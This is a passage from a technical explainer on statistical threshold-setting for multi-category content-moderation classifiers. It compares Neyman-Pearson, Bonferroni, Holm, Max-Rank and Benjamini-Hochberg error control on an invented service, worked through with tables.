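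Their solution, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that returns a score. The operator chooses a limit α on the false-alarm rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it, then sorts the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, flagging only messages that score above it. To find k, imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of all harmless messages exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal one. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

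v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. The algorithm takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. If even the highest score isn't enough, the sample is too small. The minimum follows from the same formula as the zero-miss test, so a 1% limit with a δ of 5% needs 299 harmless messages.

For a 1% limit and a δ of 5%, these are typical results on the invented service with a single score:

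| Harmless sample | Scores allowed above the threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 2,300 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,600 | 403 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 8,300 | 270 |

With 10,000 messages, the operator allows 83 above the threshold instead of 100. The extra certainty adds about 35 misses a day compared with a threshold at exactly 1%, which seems like a small increase. With 299 messages, it adds about 370 a day.

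The formula assumes that the messages are independent, come from the same source as future traffic, and are labeled correctly. If some harmful messages are mislabeled as harmless, the algorithm sets the threshold too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold, and proves that the true false-alarm rate stays within the limit with high probability.

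The algorithm can limit misses instead if harmful and harmless messages swap roles. With 100 harmful examples, a 5% limit and a δ of 5%, the threshold may miss one of them. Sandireddy uses a looser rule, setting the threshold at the k-th lowest harmful score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 100 examples, that threshold may miss four, because the rule keeps the miss rate within 5% only on average over many calibration sets.

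That rule met its overall targets for both fire detectors, but at the 5% target they still missed over 8% of the images that showed only smoke, so here too the overall miss rate understated the problem in one category. Some of the missed images had a score of zero, so no usable threshold could have caught them. Setting the target at 1% raised the false alarm rate to between 7% and 22%.

### What ten separate thresholds add up to

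If the operator divides δ among the categories, the umbrella algorithm keeps all of them within their own limits with high probability. But no choice of δ limits the number of people who get flagged by one category or another. Here is what happens when the service applies the same rule in all ten categories, with 1,250 harmful messages a day in each group:

| Rule in every category | Threshold | Harmless messages flagged a day | Misses a day | Precision |
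| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest F1 | 3.536 | 809 | 1,606 | 81% |
| Recall of 95% | 2.355 | 36,337 | 250 | 12% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 2.326 | 39,207 | 235 | 11% |
| Youden's index | 2.000 | 87,502 | 114 | 5% |

With a 1% limit per category, the service catches 95.3% of harmful messages, the same share as with a single score, but the extra false alarms cut precision from 32% to 11%. Each category would still meet its target when tested separately.

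Separate thresholds also change how the operator implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. Each group has a quarter of the harm, so a message right at one group's threshold has only a 0.46% chance of belonging to that group. The operator is therefore treating a miss as 216 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 54 times when the same 1% limit applied to a single score.

Tuning for F1, by contrast, flags very few harmless messages but misses almost a third of the harmful ones. Operators might want either outcome, but those who tune one category at a time end up with one they didn't choose.

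### Searching for all thresholds together

The alternative is to set a goal for the whole system and search for the combination of thresholds that best meets it. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) is an early example in content moderation. Its goal was the highest recall at a required precision, both measured on the final decision to remove a post.

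An ordinary optimiser can't do this directly. A small change in a threshold usually changes no decision at all, so there is no slope to follow. Son and colleagues first replace each score with its rank, which puts all categories on the same scale. Then, to calculate the slope, they pretend that the step from "not flagged" to "flagged" is a smooth curve around the threshold, so that posts close to it pull it up or down. The search minimises

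−recall + λ × max(required precision − precision, 0),

where λ is a large penalty for falling short of the required precision. It takes a few seconds and leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

They tested the method on Korean comments with nine categories of hate speech, removing a comment if any category flagged it. The table gives the recall at each required precision, taking the best of three penalties for the joint search:

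| Required precision | 0.5 everywhere | One category at a time | Joint search | Model trained for this exact policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90.7% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| 95% | Not reached | 48.8% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| 97.5% | Not reached | 32.2% | 74.5% | 78.6% |

Tuning one category at a time did far worse than joint search, and at 90% precision it did worse than not tuning at all. On 23,596 items from Azar, a social app, joint search over ten categories reached a precision of 98.5% and caught 6.5% more harmful content than thresholds set by the company's experts.

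These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Son and colleagues describe no separate test split for the thresholds, so they seem to have tuned and scored them on the same data. Picking the best of three penalties inflates the gains a little more. The gap between their method and one-at-a-time tuning is too large for this to explain, but the 6.5% gain on Azar could shrink noticeably on new posts.

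Joint search helps most when categories differ. Suppose that 4,000 of the invented service's 5,000 harmful messages a day are hate or harassment, and the other three groups share the remaining 1,000. The operator wants to flag at most 1% of harmless messages in total:

| | Same threshold everywhere | Joint search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for hate and harassment | 2.806 | 2.461 |
| Threshold for the other groups | 2.806 | 3.082 |
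| Misses a day | 580 | 427 |
| Miss rate for hate and harassment | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Miss rate for the other groups | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The search prevents 153 misses a day without adding false alarms, but it does this by letting through more of the rare harm, including self-harm. An operator who doesn't want that has to add weights or a separate miss limit for each grave category before starting the search.

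The more combinations a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that only looks good. Ten thresholds with 20 possible values each make about ten trillion combinations. Take one that really flags 1.1% of harmless messages. On a sample of 10,000, it has an 18% chance of appearing to stay within 1%, and among many such combinations the search will favour those that got lucky. Setting one threshold per group instead of one per category leaves fewer combinations to get lucky with. The operator should also tune on one part of the calibration set and measure the errors on another, and if the thresholds fail there, get fresh data before trying again. (Some newer methods build a statistical guarantee into the search.)

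## Limiting the chance of any false alarm

When each of the invented service's ten categories flags 1% of harmless messages, 3.9% of harmless messages get at least one flag. Statisticians call this buildup of false alarms the multiple-testing problem. Their methods let an operator limit the share of harmless messages that get any flag, then choose the ten thresholds to meet that limit.

### One message, ten tests

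Checking a message against a category is a test of the null hypothesis that the message does not belong in that category. Flagging the message means rejecting that hypothesis, and a false alarm means rejecting it when it is true. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm among a set of tests.

If the message is harmless, all ten hypotheses are true and any flag is a false alarm, so the FWER equals the any-category false-alarm rate.

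The "family" here is the ten tests on one message. If it were instead all the tests in a day, and the operator wanted a 99% chance of no false alarms, the service could flag only about one harmless message in 100 million. Its thresholds would rise to about 5.85, and it would catch only 3% of the harm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that when one calibration set serves many new data points, hardly any method beats dividing the limit by the number of points, because their errors become nearly independent as the calibration set grows. An operator can, however, exploit the overlap between categories on the same message.

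### Conformal p-values

A p-value measures how unusual a score would be if the null hypothesis were true. The conformal version needs only a sample of harmless messages and no assumption about how their scores are distributed. For a new message with score s in some category, and n harmless calibration messages,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

If the new message is harmless and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 messages. The chance that p is at most 0.1% is therefore at most 0.1%, no matter how good the classifier is.

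With n harmless messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a cut-off of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them. With only 500, the classifier could never flag anything in that category. With 999, it flags a message only if it scores above all of them, and with 10,000, only if it scores above the tenth-highest. A p-value cut-off is thus an ordinary threshold on a scale that means the same thing in every category.

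The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that it may not hold for the one set the operator has. At a cut-off of 0.1%, about 37% of calibration sets with 999 messages give a true false-alarm rate above 0.1%, and 5% give a rate above 0.3%. With 10,000 messages, 95% of sets give a true rate between 0.05% and 0.17%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that, with a probability the operator chooses, are valid at every cut-off at once. The umbrella algorithm offers the same kind of protection for a single cut-off.

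### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit α by the number of categories m. With a limit of 1% and ten categories, each category may flag up to 0.1% of harmless messages. The share of harmless messages flagged by at least one category can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, even when categories overlap, so it stays within ten times 0.1%, or 1%.

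This proof assumes nothing about how the categories depend on each other. The proof in Timans and colleagues' appendix doesn't assume independence either, although they list Bonferroni among the corrections that do. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, more accurately describe Bonferroni as taking a worst-case view of dependence. The worst case occurs when no two categories ever raise a false alarm on the same message.

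Šidák's correction does assume independence. If each category stays silent on a harmless message with probability 1 − a, all ten stay silent with probability (1 − a)^10, and setting this to 99% gives

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) = 0.1005%.

That tiny increase lets the invented service catch about two more harmful messages a day. If the alarms were mutually exclusive, Šidák's limits would add up to 1.005% and exceed the target, though by too little to notice. With ten categories and a limit this low, the choice between the two corrections hardly matters.

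Holm's method goes through the categories in order:

1. Sort the message's ten p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/10. If it is larger, flag nothing and stop.
3. Otherwise flag that category and compare the next p-value with α/9, then α/8, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large.

Take a message whose three smallest p-values are these:

| Category | p-value | Holm's cut-off | Decision |
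| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.050% | 0.100% | Flag |
| Threats | 0.105% | 0.111% | Flag |
| Violence | 0.400% | 0.125% | Stop |

Bonferroni would have flagged only the hate category. Holm's threshold can be looser after the first flag because, if that flag was right, a false alarm is possible in only the nine remaining categories. Like Bonferroni, Holm limits the chance of any false alarm however the p-values depend on each other, as long as each p-value is valid on its own.

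Holm, though, is no better than Bonferroni for deciding whether to flag a message at all. Its first step is Bonferroni's test, so it flags exactly the same messages. It only adds category flags to messages that already have one, which is useful if the category determines the response.

Those extra flags are also less well supported than the first one. The calibration messages are harmless in every category, but a hateful message that contains no violence may well get a higher violence score than harmless messages do. If so, its violence p-value is too small, and the 1% limit doesn't cover a false violence flag. The limit applies only to harmless messages, so an operator who wants the right categories on harmful ones has to check those separately.

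None of these methods limits how many harmful messages a service misses. A service that never flags a message has an FWER of zero, even though it misses every harmful one. On the invented service, Bonferroni's limit of 0.1% sets every threshold at 3.090, where the service misses 18% of harmful messages, or 907 a day.

Under Bonferroni, adding a category also raises every threshold, even if the new category is redundant. Suppose the team splits one self-harm category into two that always raise their alarms together. No additional harmless messages get flagged, but Bonferroni now divides the 1% by eleven, and the higher thresholds make the service miss about 40 more harmful messages a day. This could easily happen with a real taxonomy, since several of OpenAI's 13 categories are subsets of others.

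### Unequal budgets

The shares don't have to be equal. Bonferroni's proof works for any set of limits that add up to 1%, so the operator can give severe categories a larger share. Here the three self-harm categories get 0.2% each and the other seven divide the remaining 0.4%, with 1,250 harmful messages a day in each group:

| | Equal shares | More for self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for each self-harm category | 0.1% | 0.2% |
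| Limit for each other category | 0.1% | 0.057% |
| Self-harm messages missed | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Other harmful messages missed | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Total misses a day | 907 | 1,017 |

The larger share prevents 63 self-harm misses a day and causes 173 misses in other categories. It is worthwhile if missing a self-harm message is about three times as bad as missing something else, which most operators would probably accept. The operator should choose the shares before looking at the calibration data, because choosing the split that gives the best result on those data can push the chance of any false alarm above the limit.

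### Setting the cut-off on the highest rank

The Bonferroni thresholds for the invented service are stricter than necessary because categories within a group tend to raise false alarms on the same messages. An operator can account for this overlap without modelling it by taking each harmless message's highest category score and setting the threshold from those scores.

The scores need a common scale first. Suppose harmless scores in the violence group were spread twice as widely as in the other groups. A single cut-off on the raw scores would have to be about 4.65 to keep the total at 1%, almost all the false alarms would come from violence, and the other three groups would catch only 26% of their harmful messages. Ranks solve this problem. *Max-Rank*, the method of Timans and colleagues, has four steps:

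1. In each category, rank the n harmless calibration scores from 1 (lowest) to n (highest).
2. For each message, keep only its highest rank in any category.
3. Sort these highest ranks from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it r.
4. In each category, flag new messages that score above the r-th lowest calibration score.

With 10,000 harmless messages and a limit of 1%, the position is 9,901, so at most 99 calibration messages lie above the cut-off in at least one category. A message that ranks high in three categories counts only once toward the 99. On the invented service, where four independent groups share the 99, each category has about 24 or 25 messages above its threshold, compared with about ten under Bonferroni.

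(To combine this with unequal shares, the operator can compute a p-value for each category, divide it by that category's weight, and set the cut-off on the smallest result.)

The idea goes back to a 1993 book by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young. In a typical use, a researcher compares thousands of genes between sick and healthy patients. The researcher shuffles the "sick" and "healthy" labels among the patients, recomputes every p-value, records the smallest, and repeats this many times. The cut-off is the value that the smallest p-value falls below in only a share α of the shuffles. Each patient's measurements stay together, so the shuffled data keep the correlations between genes. Moderation doesn't need the shuffling, because the harmless messages already show what scores look like when every null hypothesis is true.

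*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) shows that if m tests fall into B independent blocks, and the tests within a block always agree, the best cut-off for each test is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/B). Bonferroni's real error rate in that case is only about αB/m. The invented service has ten categories in four such blocks, so the best cut-off is 0.251%, and Bonferroni's real error rate is about 0.4% when the limit is set at 1%.

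They also prove that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single cut-off can do better than the Westfall-Young method, provided that the blocks are small and few null hypotheses are false. With only ten categories, this proof is only encouraging, because it applies to very large numbers of tests. In their simulations, with 100 to 10,000 tests, the Westfall-Young method made between 20% and 250% more correct detections than Holm's. The largest gains came with many tests and strong correlations, and a moderation service should expect much smaller ones.

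### Max-Rank in experiments

Timans and colleagues first tried *Max-Rank* on simulated normal scores with an error limit of 5% and up to 20 tests. With 100,000 samples, its FWER stayed at about 5% however strongly the tests were correlated, while Bonferroni's fell towards zero as the correlation rose.

They then used it on real data to predict several quantities at once, with an interval around each prediction. An error means that at least one true value falls outside its interval, and the limit was 10%:

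| Data | Quantities predicted | Errors, no correction | Errors, Bonferroni | Errors, Max-Rank | Max-Rank's intervals compared with Bonferroni's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website traffic | 3 | 17% | 5% | 9% | 31% narrower |
| River flow | 8 | 50% | 8% | 10% | 15% narrower |
| Product prices | 16 | 50% | 4% | 10% | 29% narrower |

A narrower interval corresponds to a lower threshold in moderation. Both are improvements that the method gains by using more of the permitted errors. In the website data, a cut-off on the raw maximum, without a common scale, gave intervals 15% wider than Bonferroni's, even though Bonferroni ignores the overlap that the cut-off was meant to exploit.

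None of these experiments used moderation scores. The method doesn't depend on what the scores measure, but the size of the gain does, so the service can measure the gain only on its own harmless messages.

### How exact the limit is

With small samples, *Max-Rank* can exceed the FWER limit even when the data are exchangeable, although Timans and colleagues state that it always stays within the limit in that case. Suppose the invented service calibrates on 99 harmless messages with a limit of 1%. The third step then picks rank 99, so each threshold is the highest calibration score in its category. A new harmless message scores above the highest of 99 scores in a given group 1% of the time. It does so in at least one of the four groups 3.9% of the time, which is almost four times the limit.

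Only the calibration messages helped define the ranks, so they and the new message are no longer exchangeable once the scores have become ranks. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, make the same objection to a closely related rank method, whose guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. The simulations for *Max-Rank* also show the need for a large sample. With independent tests and a limit of 5%, it needed roughly 100 samples per test to keep close to the limit. A limit of 1% leaves less room for error and probably takes about 500 per test, or 5,000 for ten categories. With 10,000 harmless messages, the invented service's average rate would be about 1.01%, which is close enough to the 1% limit.

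An operator who wants an exact guarantee can split the harmless sample, using one half to define the ranks and the other to choose the cut-off. Fan and Sesia show that if the scale is fixed before anyone looks at the second half, the average error rate is at most α and, without ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1). Their method avoids the split because labelled data are scarce in the problems they study. Labelled harmless messages are easier to get here, especially since annotators need to check only the high-scoring ones, so splitting seems the better choice.

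The other solution is to rank the new message together with the n calibration messages. The operator finds each message's highest rank and flags the new message if its own is among the top 1%. Fan and Sesia build on this idea, as do Rousseau and Messoudi. Their methods need a good deal of mathematics because in their problems the true outcome, and so the new error, is still unknown. In moderation, the new message's scores are already known, so the calculation is easy. However, the cut-off shifts slightly with every message, so the operator gives up fixed thresholds, and individual decisions become harder to explain.

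Even an exact guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. To be 95% sure that this particular set keeps the any-category rate within 1%, the operator can apply the umbrella algorithm to the highest ranks in the second half. With 10,000 messages in that half, the algorithm allows 83 above the cut-off instead of 99. On the invented service, this adds about 60 misses a day.

### The service with a 1% limit

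| Method | Limit per category | Threshold | Harmless messages flagged a day | Misses a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1% | 2.326 | 39,207 | 235 | 11% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 3.090 | 3,974 | 907 | 51% |
| Highest rank | 0.251% | 2.806 | 9,950 | 580 | 31% |

The last row shows the highest-rank method's results with a very large calibration set. It flags the full 1% of harmless messages that the limit allows, while Bonferroni flags only 0.40%. The share of harm caught rises from 82% to 88%, and misses fall by more than a third.

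The classifier is no better than before, of course. The service catches 327 more harmful messages a day by flagging 5,976 more harmless ones, or about 18 false alarms for each additional catch. If 1% is really the most that users will tolerate, and misses are serious, this is a good use of the allowance. If the operator picked 1% because it is a round number, Bonferroni's result may be the more attractive one, with half its flags correct instead of fewer than a third. In that case the honest thing is to write 0.4% into the error budget, since a later switch to a better correction would otherwise more than double the false alarms without anyone having decided that it should. (An operator who cares mainly about precision can limit the share of false flags directly, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.)

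### When overlap is small

If false alarms were independent across the ten categories, the highest-rank method would allow each category a rate of 0.1005%, the same as Šidák. That falls to 0.1%, the same as Bonferroni, if no message triggers more than one false alarm. In either case the operator may as well use Bonferroni, which needs no joint calibration and stays within its limit even if the overlap between categories changes.

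Real services probably fall in between. If false alarms overlapped as much as the flags in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot conversations, each category could flag about 27% more harmless messages than Bonferroni allows. The invented service's classifier would then miss about 820 harmful messages a day instead of 907, which is about a quarter of the improvement possible with the four tidy groups.

The gain could also be smaller than that, because the thresholds that keep ten categories within 1% are strict, and for jointly normal scores the overlap shrinks as thresholds rise. An operator can measure the gain available in a few minutes by setting Bonferroni's thresholds and finding the share of harmless messages flagged in at least one category. If that share is 0.95%, almost nothing is left to gain, but if it is 0.4%, the highest-rank method is worth using.

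## Limiting the share of flags that are false

When the invented service limits its any-category false-alarm rate to 1%, 69% of the messages it flags are still harmless. Reviewers who work through the flagged messages may care more about the 69% than the 1%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting it in research that tests many hypotheses at once. One of the paper's examples was screening chemicals as possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the follow-up experiments, just as false flags burden reviewers.

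### Which flags to count

An operator can measure the false share among one message's flags across the ten categories, or among all the messages flagged in a day. On a harmless message every flag is false, so the false share is 100% if there is any flag and zero otherwise. The average false share, or false discovery rate (FDR), is then the probability of at least one false flag, which is the family-wise error rate. Per-message FDR control is therefore looser than family-wise control only for messages that belong to some category. If such a message gets three correct flags and one false one, its false share is 25%, but it counts as a full error in the family-wise rate.

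With all thresholds at 2.806, the per-message false share on the invented service averages about 1%, because 99% of harmless messages get no flag and count as zero. But 69% of the flagged messages in the daily queue are harmless (9,950 of about 14,370).

Limits from other fields can mislead for this reason. *Learn then Test* (2021) labels the objects in everyday photographs and limits the average false share per photo to 20%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 1.1% of photos in a test split of the same collection had no correct label. On the invented service, 99.5% of messages have no correct label, so a 20% limit on the average false share per message would allow about 200,000 false alarms a day.

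Fisch and colleagues also point out that a per-item FDR limit can force a classifier to return nothing. If an item has one true label and the model ranks it tenth, at least 90% of the labels in any output that includes it are false. They instead limit the average number of false labels per item. For moderation, a limit of 0.01 false flags per harmless message gives the same thresholds as Bonferroni, since a message with three false flags counts three times.

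### Benjamini-Hochberg on one message

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes m p-values and a limit α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a cut-off of α × i / m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off.
4. Flag that category and every category with a smaller p-value.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is the same except that it first divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten categories.

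Suppose a message has ten p-values, of which the smallest are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.013 and the other seven are above 0.2. With a limit of 5%, the cut-offs are:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| Categories flagged | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

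The seven large p-values fail under every method. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and stops at 0.009, the first to exceed its cut-off. Benjamini-Hochberg starts with the largest, moves down until one passes, and flags that category and every category with a smaller p-value. If the second-smallest p-value were 0.012, it would be above its cut-off of 0.010, but the procedure would still flag its category because the third-smallest passes.

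The cut-offs come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. Ten tests with a cut-off of 0.013 produce at most 0.13 false flags on average. This message has three flags at that cut-off, so the estimated false share is 0.13 / 3, or 4.3%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the cut-off that gives the most flags while keeping this estimate within the limit.

### When p-values depend on each other

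Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) showed that it also holds under positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that when the p-value of one true null hypothesis is higher, the other p-values are at least as likely to be high. Formally, let D be any set of p-value combinations such that raising p-values in a combination in D always gives another combination in D. For each true null hypothesis i, the probability that the p-values fall in D, given p_i = x, must never decrease as x rises.

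Dividing by 2.93 protects against every other kind of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces the worst case "quite bizarre", so the division is stricter than necessary on most data.

#### Across messages

Conformal p-values for different messages are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. If the harmless messages in that set happen to have unusually low scores, every new message looks more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive in the sense that Benjamini-Hochberg requires, so the procedure keeps its guarantee. The proof assumes that scores don't tie and that the harmless messages being tested are independent of each other and of the calibration set, so it doesn't cover cases like thousands of users forwarding the same harmless joke.

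The result matters because the dependence is enough to break other methods, even though the correlation between two harmless messages' p-values is only about 1 / (n + 2) for n calibration messages. Fisher's combination test, which combines the p-values from a batch to test whether it contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues found that it does so 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new messages as calibration messages.

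Without that proof, a cautious operator would have to use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure on the daily queue. For a million messages, the procedure divides the limit on the false share by 14.4. With a 10% limit, the invented service would then catch 29% of harmful messages instead of 59%.

#### Across categories

The proof doesn't show whether Benjamini-Hochberg is valid across the ten categories of one message. Those p-values depend on each other mainly because they come from the same text, which the calibration set doesn't affect. A trigger word that raises several scores creates positive dependence. But if a classifier divides a probability of 1 among its categories, a higher score in one leaves less for the others, so the dependence may be negative.

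Benjamini and Yekutieli give a condition that is easier to check. If the scores are jointly normal, it is enough that the score for each category the message doesn't belong to has a correlation of zero or more with every other category's score. The invented service meets this condition. Real scores are rarely normal, so non-negative correlations on a real service suggest that the limit holds but don't prove it.

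An operator can avoid having to know how the labels depend on each other by testing on whole messages. Fisch and colleagues do the same, because the dependence between labels is unknown but the items are exchangeable. The operator runs Benjamini-Hochberg on each message in a harmless sample that played no part in computing the p-values, and counts the messages that get any flag. If the limit is 1% and the procedure flags 2% of the messages, the dependence is pushing the rate above the limit, and the operator has to set a lower one.

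On the invented service, the procedure does surprisingly well:

| Method with a 1% limit per message | Harmless messages flagged a day | Misses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 3,974 | 907 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 9,950 | 591 |
| Highest rank | 9,950 | 580 |

The three self-harm categories always have the same p-value, so under Benjamini-Hochberg they all pass if that value is at most 3/10 of 1%, or 0.3%. Bonferroni would require 0.1%. Benjamini-Hochberg gets nearly all the benefit of the overlap without joint calibration. The gain would be smaller with real categories, whose scores are similar but not identical.

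### The daily queue

To limit the false share of a day's flagged messages, the operator gives each message one p-value, based on its highest rank in any category, and runs Benjamini-Hochberg on all million of them. For a large queue the FDR is roughly one minus precision. A 10% limit leads to these results on the invented service, with other limits for comparison:

| Limit on the false share | False-alarm rate per category | Threshold | Harmless messages flagged a day | Misses a day | Harm caught |
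| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.10% | 3.08 | 4,110 | 894 | 82% |
| 20% | 0.022% | 3.52 | 855 | 1,580 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.008% | 3.77 | 329 | 2,040 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.003% | 3.99 | 133 | 2,474 | 51% |

A 10% limit makes the service miss two harmful messages in five. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) defines the local false discovery rate as the probability that an item with a given score is a false alarm. At the threshold of 3.77, this rate is about 40%, so the operator leaves up messages just below the threshold that are almost 60% likely to be harmful. That makes sense only if a miss is at most about two-thirds as bad as a false alarm, as it may be for reports to the police.

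#### How common harm is

The threshold also depends on how much harm there is. With the same classifier and the same 10% limit:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Threshold | Harm caught | Harmless messages flagged a day | Chance that a harmless message gets flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 4.43 | 33% | 18 | 0.002% |
| 0.5% | 3.77 | 59% | 329 | 0.033% |
| 5% | 3.03 | 83% | 4,630 | 0.49% |

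If harm became ten times as common, say during a coordinated harassment campaign, an innocent user would be about 15 times as likely to be flagged, because each correct flag raises the number of false flags the limit allows.

Benjamini and Hochberg considered this an advantage, because an error matters less among many findings. If a new drug beats the old one on a dozen measures, one false result among them need not change the conclusion. That reasoning suits reviewers, who spend most of their time on real harm either way, but not users, because a person suspended by mistake gains nothing from the nine correct suspensions in the same batch. An operator whose flags affect users directly should also keep a limit on the any-category false-alarm rate.

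#### How much calibration data it takes

When at most 10% of flags may be false, the service flags only 0.033% of harmless messages, or about three in a calibration set of 10,000. If the operator set the threshold at the third-highest of 10,000 harmless scores, the actual share of flags that are false would have a 95% range of about 3% to 18%. The operator would need about 300,000 harmless messages to have 100 above the threshold.

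The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, like that of the p-values themselves, holds only on average over calibration sets. The more cautious p-values of Bates and colleagues make it hold with a chosen certainty for the particular calibration set used. For 90% certainty, however, their simplest version raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/n to 4.6/n, where n is the number of calibration messages. With 10,000 calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is 0.046%, and Benjamini-Hochberg could flag messages only if at least 4,605 a day scored above the entire calibration set. Only about 2,500 typically do, so the service would flag nothing. With 100,000 calibration messages, it would catch about 53% of the harm, not far below the 59%.

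*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) lists reliance on averages as a limitation of most existing methods. The FDR is an average, so the actual false share on a given day, called the false discovery proportion, can be higher. Chance moves this share by only about a percentage point either way when 3,290 messages are flagged, but by much more when only ten are. On a large queue, the calibration set is therefore a bigger concern than daily chance variation.

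### Rare categories

A low false share for the whole queue can hide a category whose flags are mostly false. Suppose only 50 of the invented service's 5,000 harmful messages a day concern self-harm, and the other three groups share the rest equally. With one threshold of 3.77 for all categories, the day's queue looks like this:

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
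| Self-harm | 30 | 82 | 74% |
| Other groups | 2,931 | 247 | 8% |
| Whole queue | 2,961 | 329 | 10% |

Efron found a similar effect in brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations. With a 10% limit, a pooled analysis found 198 locations with a difference, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analysed the halves separately, he found none in the back and 281 in the front. The pooled analysis had produced findings in the back half that the data from that half alone didn't support, and had missed some in the front.

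The natural response is to limit the FDR in each category or group separately. Efron shows that this doesn't loosen the overall limit. If the share of flags that are false is 10% in every group, it is also 10% in the combined queue, at least when each group has a reasonable number of flags. This isn't true of Bonferroni, which limits the chance of any false flag. With a 5% limit in each of two groups, the overall chance can be almost 10%.

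Separate limits help the common categories here but hurt the rare one:

| | One limit for the whole queue | Separate 10% limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm threshold | 3.77 | 4.69 |
| Self-harm messages caught, of 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Threshold for the other groups | 3.77 | 3.68 |
| Other harmful messages caught, of 4,950 | 2,931 | 3,091 |

The self-harm flags are now 90% correct, but the service misses three-quarters of the self-harm messages. Catching a rare and serious harm may require accepting a high share of false flags, and an operator who can review 112 self-harm flags a day should probably accept the 74% false share. Measuring each category's false share separately still helps operators avoid automatically suspending accounts over flags that are mostly wrong.

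The FDR is also hard to estimate for small groups. By Efron's approximation, the estimate has a relative error of about 30% when the expected number of flags is ten. With separate limits, the self-harm group would have about 14 flags a day, so it makes sense to pool its flags over a week or a month. On a day when a category has no real harm, every flag in it is false, so its false share is 0% if it raises no flags and 100% if it raises any. A 10% daily limit would therefore let it raise flags on only one such day in ten.

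#### Flags that name the wrong category

A flag can also be right that a message is harmful but wrong about the kind of harm. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that could address both this error and the flagging of harmless messages. For each item, the method produces a list of classes that may be the true one, and it reports only items whose list is informative. It controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported items whose list leaves out the true class.

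In moderation, "harmless" could be one of the classes, and a list would be informative if it excluded that class. A harmless message that gets reported would then count as an error, and so would a violent message whose list contains only hate. Limiting errors to 10% of all messages can still leave more than 10% of the informative lists wrong. A list that contains every class can't be wrong, so the errors concentrate among the informative lists, which people act on. Gazin and colleagues' InfoSP procedure compensates by making the reported lists slightly longer.

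InfoSP can also limit the comparison to calibration messages from the class in question. Its guarantee then still holds if some kinds of harm become more or less common. However, the method assumes that each item has exactly one true class, which is false for a message that is both hateful and violent. The false coverage rate is an average over everything reported, so, like the FDR, it can be low even when a rare category performs badly.

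### Messages that arrive one at a time

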